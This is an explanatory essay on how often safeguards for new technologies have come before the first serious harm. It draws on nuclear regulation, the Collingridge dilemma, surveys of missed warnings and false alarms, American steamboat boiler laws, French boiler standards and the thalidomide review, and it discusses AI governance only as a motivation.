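# How often technology safeguards have come before the first serious harm

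## What it means for a safeguard to come before harm

A safeguard is a rule, device, procedure or agreed restraint meant to prevent or limit harm. Examples include a speed limit, the steel shell around a nuclear reactor, and an agreement among biologists to put off an experiment. People have long argued about whether safeguards come before a technology has badly hurt anyone or only afterwards.

The popular view is that safeguards come after harm. The NZ Herald explains the industry adage "Safety regulations are written in blood" as meaning that improvements come only after major traumatic incidents. The idea dates back to at least 1901, when Michigan's Commissioner of Railroads wrote "Railroad rules have been written in blood" in an annual report, according to Daily Kos' *East Palestine Rail Disaster Example of Much Broader Regulatory Failure in US*.

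People now say much the same about artificial intelligence. Wray (2026) complained in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* that safety "too often becomes urgent only after something goes wrong". The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of one AI company, whom he did not name, had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate.

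The adage may well be right as a loose generalisation. Taken strictly, with the word "only" in it, it is a much bigger claim, and one clear counterexample would disprove it. If the strict version were true, planning ahead would be futile for any technology whose first serious accident might be enormous. About the best anyone could hope for would be what the unnamed executive hoped for, a warning shot (an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger visible to the public and to governments). Officials would also always have an excuse for not trying. If the strict version is false, somebody has managed to act early, and it is worth finding out how.

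Governments deciding when to act on AI risks face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. How much weight to give each risk depends partly on the results of past early action, and counting those cases requires a definition of what qualifies.

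### The terms

The first serious harm is the first event, or the first established pattern of damage, of the kind a safeguard is aimed at. The definition includes patterns because some harms, unlike a factory explosion, don't happen on a specific date. Illness from a slow poison, for example, builds up across a population and can be dated only roughly, by when the evidence became persuasive.

An anticipatory safeguard is in force before the first serious harm of the kind it is meant to prevent. A reactive safeguard is one that people adopt because that harm has already happened. A rule drafted before an accident that takes effect a month after it is not anticipatory, because it was not yet protecting anyone when the accident happened.

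Foresight can fail in two ways. In a missed warning, nobody acts on a credible early warning, and the harm follows. In a false alarm, people adopt a safeguard against a danger that turns out to be absent or trivial.

A false alarm and a complete success look the same from the outside, because in both cases people take precautions and nothing happens. Telling them apart takes separate evidence that the danger was real, such as later research or harm in a place that lacked the safeguard. In *Averting Catastrophe*, the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States despite several close calls. They allowed that the country might have been lucky, that the damage might not have shown up yet, or that officials might have avoided each danger in a one-off way that taught them nothing they could apply elsewhere.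 They set out to explore a fourth explanation, a deliberate process of monitoring and reducing risks, and came to think that much of such a process existed. The absence of catastrophe cannot by itself show which of the four is right, so evidence that a safeguard came before any harm is not enough to show that it prevented harm.

### One technology, two answers

Even the dates can mislead, as the history of civil nuclear power in the United States shows. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency then in charge of all American nuclear work, set up a committee of outside scientists to judge whether planned reactors would endanger the public. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and also required the AEC to write regulations protecting public health. Walker (2000) recounts in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* that the agency's staff soon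 produced radiation standards, qualifications for operators and a two-step licensing procedure. By August 1955 five power companies had announced plans to build plants, but none had yet built one.

The accidents came decades after the safeguards. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the worst failure in the history of the American industry, residents within fifty miles received on average less than 1 percent of their normal yearly background dose of radiation, according to Morone and Woodhouse. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the legal scholar Edward Parson, puts the toll of the 1986 Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union at roughly thirty-five deaths soon afterward and about 4,000 projected premature deaths from cancer. If the harm in question is a civil reactor accident that injures the public, the American safeguards came well before it.

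Yet Walker's history, the regulator's own, opens with Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The 1947 committee already knew that radiation from nuclear fission could kill. If the harm is defined as fission killing people, it first occurred in August 1945, before there were any reactor rules.

Both descriptions are accurate, and no further fact about reactors would settle which one to use. This is a weakness in arguments over the adage, because the choice of description can determine the result. If the harm is described broadly enough, some earlier disaster will always fit, and every safeguard will look reactive. Nearly every safeguard looks anticipatory under a description as narrow as the first death from a particular model of valve. The best way to avoid this problem is to choose the description before looking at the dates, based on what the people adopting the safeguard were trying to prevent. In 1947,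 they were trying to prevent a reactor from releasing radioactivity onto the people living near it.

### Three questions to ask of every case

A fair classification therefore starts with three questions. What kind of harm was the safeguard aimed at? At what scale? And harm to whom?

Whether safeguards came first in the nuclear case depends on the kind of harm counted. Scale also matters, because almost everything hurts somebody. Morone and Woodhouse point out that even coins are dangerous, since toddlers swallow them. They limited their study to threats that could kill thousands of people a year rather than tens or hundreds, though they admitted that they had no precise measure of severity. Chernobyl's projected toll, about 4,000 deaths in total, might not meet that threshold. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) divides severity into scope, the size of the group at risk, and intensity, how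 badly each member would suffer. A safeguard can come before the first disaster that kills thousands but after many accidents that killed one or two people each, so anyone who says it came first should specify which harm they mean.

Workers are often overlooked in judging whether a safeguard came before harm. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved a pesticide called leptophos for use on lettuce and tomatoes, despite evidence suggesting that it caused nervous disorders. Workers at the Texas plant that made it then developed severe nervous disorders, and after press coverage the agency quickly withdrew its approval. This was a missed warning for those workers, but Morone and Woodhouse record no harm to consumers before the withdrawal.

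Cases like that are neither clearly "anticipatory" nor clearly "reactive", because harm to another group prompted the safeguard before the protected group had suffered. The same thing happens between countries. In late 1925 a British family fell ill with arsenic poisoning from imported American apples, which growers had sprayed with arsenic compounds. Inspectors found contaminated American fruit all over Britain, the newspapers covered it harshly, and the British government threatened a complete embargo. American shippers then limited the arsenic on fruit for export, and fruit for the home market gradually got cleaner too. American newspapers had wrongly blamed spray residues for an outbreak around Philadelphia that same year. The British poisoning therefore led to some protection for American consumers.

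Harm from one technology can also prompt safeguards on another. In civil nuclear power, for example, the harm came from a bomb and the safeguard went onto a power station. Safeguards prompted by harm elsewhere need a category between anticipatory and reactive. They count against the strict adage because the people they protect did not have to die first, but they are weaker evidence of foresight because the knowledge came from harm to others. Counting them as purely anticipatory would overstate how often people foresaw the harm, and calling them reactive would hide the fact that people can learn from other people's disasters.

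### Where trial and error breaks down

The timing of a safeguard matters mainly because the first serious harm can be large. People learn most things by making mistakes. According to Morone and Woodhouse, social scientists who study decision making generally agree that complex problems require trial and error, because great uncertainty at the start makes some errors inevitable and organisations improve by noticing and correcting them. To do so, organisations need feedback, which is information from tests, small failures or experience that shows whether a safeguard works.

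Sometimes feedback comes quickly and takes little effort to get. Beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after American farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Early entomologists tested this by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling growers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming, and orchardists quickly adopted the practice.

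Other hazards are harder to manage by trial and error. Some trials are too large, because a policy that affects the whole atmosphere exposes billions of people at once. Some damage is irreversible or nearly so. A contaminated aquifer can take centuries to recover, and an extinct species does not come back. Feedback can also arrive very late. Persuasive evidence about the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence about lead and asbestos took longer. Meanwhile the damage grows, and physical and social processes gain momentum that makes a late correction harder than an early one. Morone and Woodhouse also note that American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals when they wrote, far too many for anyone to watch each one for early signs of trouble.

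They found this case less damning than they had expected. Trial and error had worked tolerably well for pesticides. Long lags had slowed learning without stopping it, and most Americans seemed safer from pesticides in the 1980s than a generation or two before. They thought this was partly because the ecosystem had so far tolerated pesticides better than anyone could reasonably expect. They also cautioned that cancers appear twenty to thirty years after exposure, and that industry had produced about ten times as many synthetic chemicals between 1965 and 1985 as in all earlier history, so the full effects were not yet known in 1988.

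Bostrom applies the argument to the extreme case of existential risk, the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He argues that the reactive approach is "unworkable" here because nobody would be left to apply the lesson, which is hard to dispute. Feedback can still help with the largest dangers if small failures resemble the large one closely enough for people to learn about it from them. Bostrom himself notes in passing that impacts by small meteors help people estimate the odds of a big one. Refusing every trial would also make it harder to learn about safety, since much of what people know about it came from trials.

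### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the timing problem its standard form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. According to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), he started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects. People must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them.

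However, the two conditions tend to hold at different times. Collingridge wrote that people can control a technology early on, but they know too little then about the harm it will do to society to justify intervening. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes a more concise version, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

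Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 designers and governments could have changed the car and its uses with little effort, but nobody could have predicted leaded petrol or urban air pollution. By the time Collingridge was writing, everyone could see the damage, but little could be changed. He called the first problem the prediction horn of the dilemma and the second the control horn. He argued that technologies become rigid because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Parson also stresses politics, arguing that by the time regulators understand a product, people with money and influence want it to continue, and that environmental regulation is "often stuck in catch-up mode".

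Collingridge's account is in one respect gloomier than the adage. According to the adage, deaths at least lead to rules. In Collingridge's account, people learn from the deaths, but rules may still come slowly and at great expense, or not at all. An anticipatory safeguard means that someone overcame the difficulty of predicting the harm.

Collingridge's response to the dilemma of control was to make decisions corrigible, so that people could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost, rather than to rely on better forecasting. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list several related remedies, including keeping options open, managing entrenchment and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. They also note that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the arguments around it.

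Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of what might go wrong. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out how much it was worth spending to monitor it. Collingridge's approach therefore needs some of the prediction he rules out. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, and many technologies fall in between.

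The nuclear case supports Croy here, and also Parson's later revision of the dilemma, in which a new technology can carry a familiar danger. The AEC's advisers could not calculate how likely a reactor accident was. As late as 1956, the chairman of their safety committee told Congress that whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". But the advisers knew what a large release of radioactivity would do to a town, and that was enough to start writing rules.

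## What existing surveys have counted

The American reactor rules are an example of a safeguard that came first, but nobody has measured how often that happens. To measure it, researchers would need to take a fair sample of dangerous technologies and record whether the first safeguard or the first serious harm came earlier for each one. They have made several partial counts, most of them designed to answer some other question.

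The best sample comes from the debate over whether Europe or the United States is more cautious. A popular view, described in The Regulatory Review, is that American health, safety and environmental standards tended to be stricter until about 1990, and European ones since. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested this view in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* because they thought earlier studies had relied on a few prominent cases. They collected every risk ranking and study of risk perception that they could find from 1970 onwards, reduced the 11,992 entries to 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 of those at random. Two researchers scored each risk for every year from 1970 through 2004, giving +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were, and 0 if the two were equal or impossible to compare.

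The average was very close to zero, with weak signs that Europe became relatively stricter after about 1990. Neither side was ever stricter on 33 of the 100 risks, and for 12 of those the researchers found no regulation anywhere. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014), which summarises a later book on the same subject co-edited by Wiener and Hammitt, describes both sides as applying precaution occasionally and selectively.

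These scores compare two governments with each other, so if both acted thirty years too late, they would tie. Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare the date of a regulation with the date the risk materialised or the date people first became aware of it. They also recorded when governments enacted rules rather than when the rules took effect. The missing dates could be added, but it would take a lot of work, since building the list alone took a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants about a year. The sample would still be skewed, because most of the entries came from academic studies of things people already worried about, and these would rarely include a danger that engineers had dealt with before anyone worried about it.

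### How the list changes the answer

Random sampling matters because the usual ways of finding cases bias the result in one direction or the other. An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose 100 technologies are truly dangerous, 30 of them get safeguards before any serious harm, and 24 of those safeguards work. The true share with safeguards before serious harm is 30 percent.

A researcher who starts from accidents will find 76 technologies, 70 that nobody guarded in time and six whose safeguards failed. Only six of the 76, about 8 percent, had a safeguard first. The list omits the 24 technologies whose early safeguards worked, because they had no accidents. Since all six safeguards on the list failed, the researcher would also conclude that early safeguards never work, when four out of five did.

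Suppose another researcher starts from every danger that people took seriously, including 20 imaginary ones, all of which people guarded against. That list has 120 entries, and 50 of them, or about 42 percent, had a safeguard first. The safeguards also look more effective than they were. No harm followed in 44 of the 50 cases, but in 20 of those 44 there was nothing to prevent. Someone who collected only famous examples of foresight would find that the safeguard came first in 100 percent of cases.

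The figures are made up, so they aren't evidence about the real share. But the real surveys have the same biases, and we can usually tell the direction of each survey's bias.

### Lists of missed warnings

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published two large volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first, from 2001, covers asbestos, benzene, mad cow disease and other well-known failures. Its editors asked each case's author when the first credible scientific warning had appeared and when regulators had taken their main actions. The closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, reports that the gap usually ran to years or decades, and in some cases to more than a century. The editors found clear examples of precaution "relatively scarce" even after the 1970s and 1980s, when people explicitly recognised the need for the precautionary principle, the view that lack of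 full proof is no reason to delay action against a serious possible harm.

The individual histories show serious failures to investigate possible harm. Between 1898 and the 1920s, people gave clear warnings about asbestos and called for studies of workers' deaths. Nobody systematically monitored the health effects, although the techniques of the day would have allowed it. In the 1960s an expert committee in Britain foresaw many of the later problems with giving antibiotics to farm animals, but researchers did not follow up its concerns about resistance until the 1990s. After the discovery of mad cow disease in 1986, the British government kept telling the public that there was no evidence of danger, although nobody was looking for it.

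The first volume is strong evidence that people ignore good warnings, but it is close to useless as evidence of how often they do so, because every case study in it was a missed warning. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, that the editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Neither a request for late lessons nor one for needless precautions would have turned up a safeguard that came early and worked. The second volume has the same slant. UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*, a notice from a United Nations disaster-management programme, describes it as having 20 new case studies and a focus on danger signals that went unheeded.

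### Searches for foresight

Other researchers have looked for successes. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, wanted precedents for preparing for advanced AI. Its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) searched for people who had tackled a severe and complex problem decades in advance, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether their efforts were working.

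One researcher spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 leads and scored each one from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The number of years in advance had a weight of 20 and lack of feedback had a weight of 10, together making up 30 of the total 44. The other weights were 5 for the need for a complex prediction, 3 for the novelty of the threat, and 2 each for severity, the specificity of the solution and the lack of wider scientific concern.

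The survey found no clear case. For comparison, it also scored two episodes that other researchers had already examined in depth. The physicist Leo Szilard's campaign to keep nuclear research secret from Germany scored 7.24, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA scored 5.70. Eleven of the new cases scored higher than Asilomar, but none scored higher than Szilard's campaign. AI Impacts judged six cases promising enough to investigate further, including the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, preparations for solar storms that could wreck power grids, and work on encryption that quantum computers cannot break.

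The ranking is very rough. On average, a case's high estimate was 80 percent above its low one, and more than half of the cases could have outscored Szilard on their high estimates. The researcher found too little about one lead, a 2006 cryptography conference, to score it.

A bigger limitation is that prescient actions in this sense are much rarer than anticipatory safeguards. A rule that takes effect one year before the first death is anticipatory, but it would score poorly on a scale that gives nearly half its weight to acting decades ahead. The highest-scoring new case may not involve a safeguard at all. Alexander Fleming used his 1945 Nobel lecture to warn that careless use of penicillin could make microbes resistant, and AI Impacts was unsure what effect the warning had. The failure to find a clear case is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary rules and devices come before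 the first serious harm. AI Impacts ruled out four leads, including Clair Patterson's work against leaded petrol, because the people involved were reacting to a problem that already existed or that they thought existed.

Its most useful result is that people usually had more feedback than the researcher had expected. The average score on the feedback criterion was 3.8, and no case scored above 7. Those preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes. Switzerland, planning its fortified mountain refuge, could see which equipment and tactics worked in other countries' wars. AI Impacts offered two interpretations. Feedback may be abundant almost everywhere, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect some too, or AI may be unusual in offering so little.

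Another possible explanation is that people mostly manage to prepare where they have feedback. A search for preparations would then find feedback nearly every time and miss the dangers nobody could start preparing for. Twenty leads from web searches, colleagues and a bounty for suggestions are not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, which Loke wrote during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, is a similar survey of private groups that restrain themselves. Loke spent one to two hours on each of 20 leads. The three criteria were whether private actors led the effort, whether the danger fell on third parties, and whether a technology was involved. Seven leads looked relevant to AI, and Loke dropped one for lack of information. The remaining six were Szilard's campaign, Asilomar, attempts by biology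 journals to restrict dangerous publications, and efforts among synthetic biologists, makers of synthetic DNA and nanotechnology companies. Loke found Szilard's campaign and Asilomar the most successful.

Loke calls such efforts rare, but private groups have had few chances to restrain themselves, because powerful technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses are themselves rare and governments developed many of them. The six cases can't give a success rate without a count of those chances. Several of the biology efforts also followed the September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001, so not all six cases were anticipatory. The two surveys share their best-known examples, and Loke cites AI Impacts' work, so their agreement that Szilard and Asilomar stand out should not count as two independent findings.

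Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back from or abandoned. Maas says many still need a great deal of analysis. Examples in Maas's essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), show why the total is not a count of safeguards. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Conflicts of interest within the state elite ended the French hovertrain project. Maas thinks that real concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure drove the decision in only a few cases.

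Even so, the list may be too short. Weapons that nobody built are much less well known than those that somebody did, and some may never have been recorded. Maas adds that people looking back tend to assume an abandoned technology could never have worked, so they miss cases where someone gave it up because of the danger. Cases missed for either reason correspond to the 24 missing successes in the invented example.

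AI Impacts has since started its own collection of valuable technologies that people declined to pursue. It has investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It estimates that forgoing such trials for COVID-19 led to between 100,000 and a million deaths.

### How many alarms were false

Critics of the precautionary principle say that acting without full proof leads regulators to chase dangers that do not exist. If that happened often, a long list of early safeguards would be much less impressive. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked 88 cases that others had called false alarms. Hansen and Tickner later gave a fuller account for the European Environment Agency.

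The researchers found the cases through interviews and a literature search, and most came from a few books critical of health scares. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had taken action, such as a ban or a compulsory label, and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk was absent. To judge this, the researchers looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and then at journal articles. They generally rejected a claim of false alarm if experts still disagreed for no clear reason. They sorted the 88 cases as follows.

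| Verdict | Cases | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain | It had damaged sensitive forests in the eastern United States |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones | Evidence on more than ten years of use was too thin |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism | No regulator restricted the vaccine |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power | Critics of the caution overlooked waste and cost |
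| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat | A ban could have cut cancer but increased botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin | The way it causes cancer in rats appears irrelevant to humans |

Swine flu was the worst of the four false alarms. In January 1976 twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. About 40 million people got the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. The programme cost the federal government over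 $100 million, and lawsuits probably cost about as much again.

The other three false alarms did less damage. The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer. American regulators were slow to allow food irradiation despite evidence that the food was safe. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a fungal blight to devastate the crop as it had the year before. The blight returned but did far less harm. The extra planting was a reactive safeguard, so false alarms can also come from expecting the last disaster to repeat.

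Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their count cannot support that. They found four false alarms among 88 alleged ones, whereas measuring how often early safeguards turn out to be needless would require a list of early safeguards. If regulators acted in all 32 undecided cases and every danger proved to be absent, the total would rise to 36. Some of these cases may never be decided, because it is so hard to prove that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had at that point classed just one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

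Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but objected that the team had used "questionable criteria" and labelled highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently. The narrower finding that lists of supposed regulatory overreaction are unreliable is harder to dispute, since in 11 of the 88 cases there had been no regulation at all.

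An older set of cases is less reassuring. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public controversies from between 1948 and 1971 that an earlier researcher had catalogued. He chose old cases so that the science had had time to develop. According to the *Resources* review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. False alarms are so much more common in Mazur's set partly because he counted warnings whether or not regulators acted on them, and because he judged every case. His starting list was also better for this purpose because it included both valid and mistaken warnings. However, it covered only dangers that became public controversies, and most rules never become controversial.

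Mazur also found that people could have distinguished many of the valid warnings from the false ones early on. The valid warnings were more likely to have come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group, and to have appeared when no other health scares were in the news. The amount of hype made no difference. These are only tendencies, as Resources points out using the example of DDT. Rachel Carson raised the alarm as a writer outside any research institution, and her readers still remembered the recent false scare over contaminated cranberries and the true one over thalidomide.

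## How accidents lead to rules

When an accident leads to a rule, the serious harm usually draws public attention first. If somebody already has a workable proposal, legislators may then pass it, and later accidents expose whatever the new law left out. American steamboat regulation followed this sequence three times in the nineteenth century, and the records are good enough to trace most of the steps.

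### Steamboats

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in June 1816, during a trial run of the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio, and scalded much of the crew. Congress knew about the problem but passed no safety law for another 22 years. In 1824 an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour, and a House bill on high-pressure boilers did not become law. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people at Memphis, and Congress asked for information.

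Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that the Treasury then paid for boiler experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, which had estimated their cost at about $1,500. It was the first time the federal government had funded private research. The investigators watched water boil in a small glass boiler and blew up other boilers in an abandoned quarry. Western boatmen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler, but the tests showed that a slow rise could be just as deadly. The institute sent its main report to Congress in 1836 and recommended inspections, minimum standards for safety devices and penalties for breaking the rules.

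So Congress had a proposal two years before it acted. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House refused to take it up. On 25 April, all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Nobody knows exactly how many people were aboard, and the death tolls vary. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) gives 81, the Senate Committee on Commerce gave 120 two years after the explosion, and *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives 151.

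Most accounts credit the *Moselle* explosion with getting the bill through the House. But in June the *Pulaski* also burst a boiler and sank off the Carolina coast, killing 138 by the committee's count. A contemporary quoted by Brockmann noticed that southern members of Congress had friends on board, and wrote that the nation "must shake off its apathy about steam navigation". The bill became law on 7 July.

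The new law, the U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A district judge appointed the inspector at the owner's request, and the owner paid the $5 fee. The inspector had to give an opinion on whether the boilers were sound, but the Act did not specify a test. The Act relied heavily on punishment after accidents. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and courts had to presume negligence after an explosion unless the owner showed otherwise.

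Gaps in the Act soon became clear. In March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported that some inspectors had issued certificates without going aboard, taking the master's word that everything was in order. The Act provided no punishment for this, "not even the penalty of removal". Inspectors seldom tested boilers under pressure because the law did not require it. The Act may even have added to the danger by requiring captains to open the safety valve whenever they stopped. The committee argued that doing so without also pumping in water left the boiler too dry. About 200 people had died in steamboat accidents in the previous year, more than the average before the Act.

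The committee wanted sworn, properly paid inspectors and a second safety valve that the engineer could not hold shut. It also wanted a hydrostatic test, in which the inspector forces water into a cold boiler at high pressure to see whether it holds. A House bill of 1844, *A Bill To amend an act*, would have set qualifications for engineers on high-pressure boats. Congress took up all of these ideas in some form, but not until 1852.

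The second law is usually linked to the *Henry Clay*, which caught fire near New York City on 28 July 1852 after racing a rival, the *Armenia*, down the Hudson (MaritimeQuest, *Daily Event for July 28, 2008*, 2008). At least 70 people died, and the boat had only two lifeboats. The new Act passed 33 days later, but senators had been drafting it since at least 1850. The *Henry Clay* was also the latest of several disasters that year. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act passed.

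This time the U.S. Congress specified what an inspection required. Each listed port got one inspector for hulls and another for boilers. The inspectors had to test every passenger steamer's boilers once a year, and they had to test high-pressure boilers at one and a half times their working pressure. Boats had to carry a life-preserver or float for each passenger, and engineers and pilots needed licences.

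Langlois and colleagues estimated the effects of the two laws from explosion and traffic figures for the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act, but explosions fell sharply after the 1852 Act. In 1853 there were 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles, compared with the 0.0095 expected from the earlier trend. In 1860 the rate was also 0.0022, but the expected rate had fallen to 0.0037. Better pumps, which kept water flowing into the boilers of a docked boat, had also spread in the years just before 1852, so they may account for part of the effect attributed to the law.

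Steamboat explosions per million person-miles had already fallen by about 90 percent between 1825 and 1852, which Langlois and colleagues attribute mainly to better machinery and management. Disasters continued because passenger traffic grew more than fortyfold over the same period. White argues that fear of sudden, random death drove the regulation, rather than any change in what Americans thought government was for. This explanation fits the figures better than the idea that Congress was responding to a rising risk.

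Congress responded most slowly to the worst disaster. On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana*, certified to carry 376 people, exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. The usual estimate is that more than 1,700 died. The boat was overloaded and had a badly repaired boiler, so the main problem was that nobody had enforced the existing law. Congress did not pass its next major steamboat law for almost six years. Newspapers that April were full of Lincoln's assassination and the end of the Civil War, which may partly explain the delay.

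In February 1871 Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* on steam vessels. It extended the rules from passenger boats to all steam vessels and removed local inspectors who lacked the required qualifications. It also let a board of supervising inspectors set many of the detailed requirements, such as the size of lifeboats and the number of fire extinguishers. In 1840 the Senate committee had thought the country too large for a central board. The board could now fix many gaps without waiting for another shipwreck to prompt Congress to act.

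### France acted on other countries' explosions

France regulated boilers much earlier in the technology's spread. In *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, the historian Fressoz writes that marine and industrial boilers in France were subject to precise standards from 1823, when the country had only about 200 steam engines and none had yet caused an accident. The interior minister decided to ban high-pressure engines near homes after learning of accidents in England and the United States.

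Industrialists objected, and the government turned to the Academy of Sciences for a compromise. A commission that included Laplace and Ampère proposed a safety valve out of the workers' reach, plus two metal plates that would melt and release the steam if the boiler got too hot. A state mining engineer in each département checked the boilers once a year. In 1828 an official circular fixed the minimum thickness of a boiler by formula:

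t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness, d is the boiler's diameter, and n is its maximum working pressure in atmospheres. Fressoz believes this is the first equation to define the legal shape of a technical object.

The French standards belong in the category between anticipatory and reactive, because they came before any harm in France but after people had died elsewhere. They also show one way around the Collingridge dilemma. When the British Parliament considered boiler safety in 1817, Britain already had thousands of boilers, and it would have been impractical to apply a new standard to them all. France adopted steam engines later, so it could learn from British and American accidents while it still had few engines to change.

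Acting early did not make French boilers much safer in the long run. In the 1860s Britain still had no government standards for industrial boilers, yet both countries had about six explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers. Insured British boilers had about two. Insurers inspected them for corrosion five times a year, including once from the inside, while French state engineers inspected only the outside, once a year. The thick walls France required gave new boilers a large safety margin, but wear was a major cause of explosions. In 1865 France dropped both the thickness rule and the annual state inspection.

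Gas storage tanks, which France regulated at about the same time, are better evidence for early standards. In the 1820s, some London gasworks were storing gas in giant sacks and old beer barrels. London didn't get a board to oversee its gasworks until 1872, after an explosion had killed 12 people in 1865. But Fressoz points out that the French national standard also made it easier to build tanks in the middle of cities, because it classed them as safe enough.

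### How a reactive law stopped a later disaster

A law passed because of one disaster can be in force before the next one happens. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Nobody tested the mixture for safety, because no law required it. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining stock only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it didn't.

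Bills to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and the bill became law in June 1938. The requirement was fairly weak, because a company could normally start selling the drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Germany and Britain. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer who as a graduate student had worked on research into the toxicity of Elixir Sulfanilamide. She found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each time she judged the application incomplete, the review period started over. Early in 1961 she read a British report of nerve damage in patients who took the drug, and began asking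 whether it was safe in pregnancy. That November the German manufacturer withdrew it after a doctor linked it to severe birth defects. About 10,000 affected babies were born worldwide, including 17 in the United States by the FDA's count.

This is unusually good evidence that a safeguard prevented harm, because other countries show what happened without it. Whether the safeguard came first depends on how the harm is described. The 1938 law came after untested medicines had killed people, but two decades before thalidomide began causing birth defects. It could stop a harm that nobody had in mind in 1938 because it put the burden of proof on the company. Kelsey didn't need to know what was wrong with thalidomide, only that Merrell had not shown it was safe. The law still depended on the reviewer to enforce it, and a less stubborn one might have let the 60 days run out.

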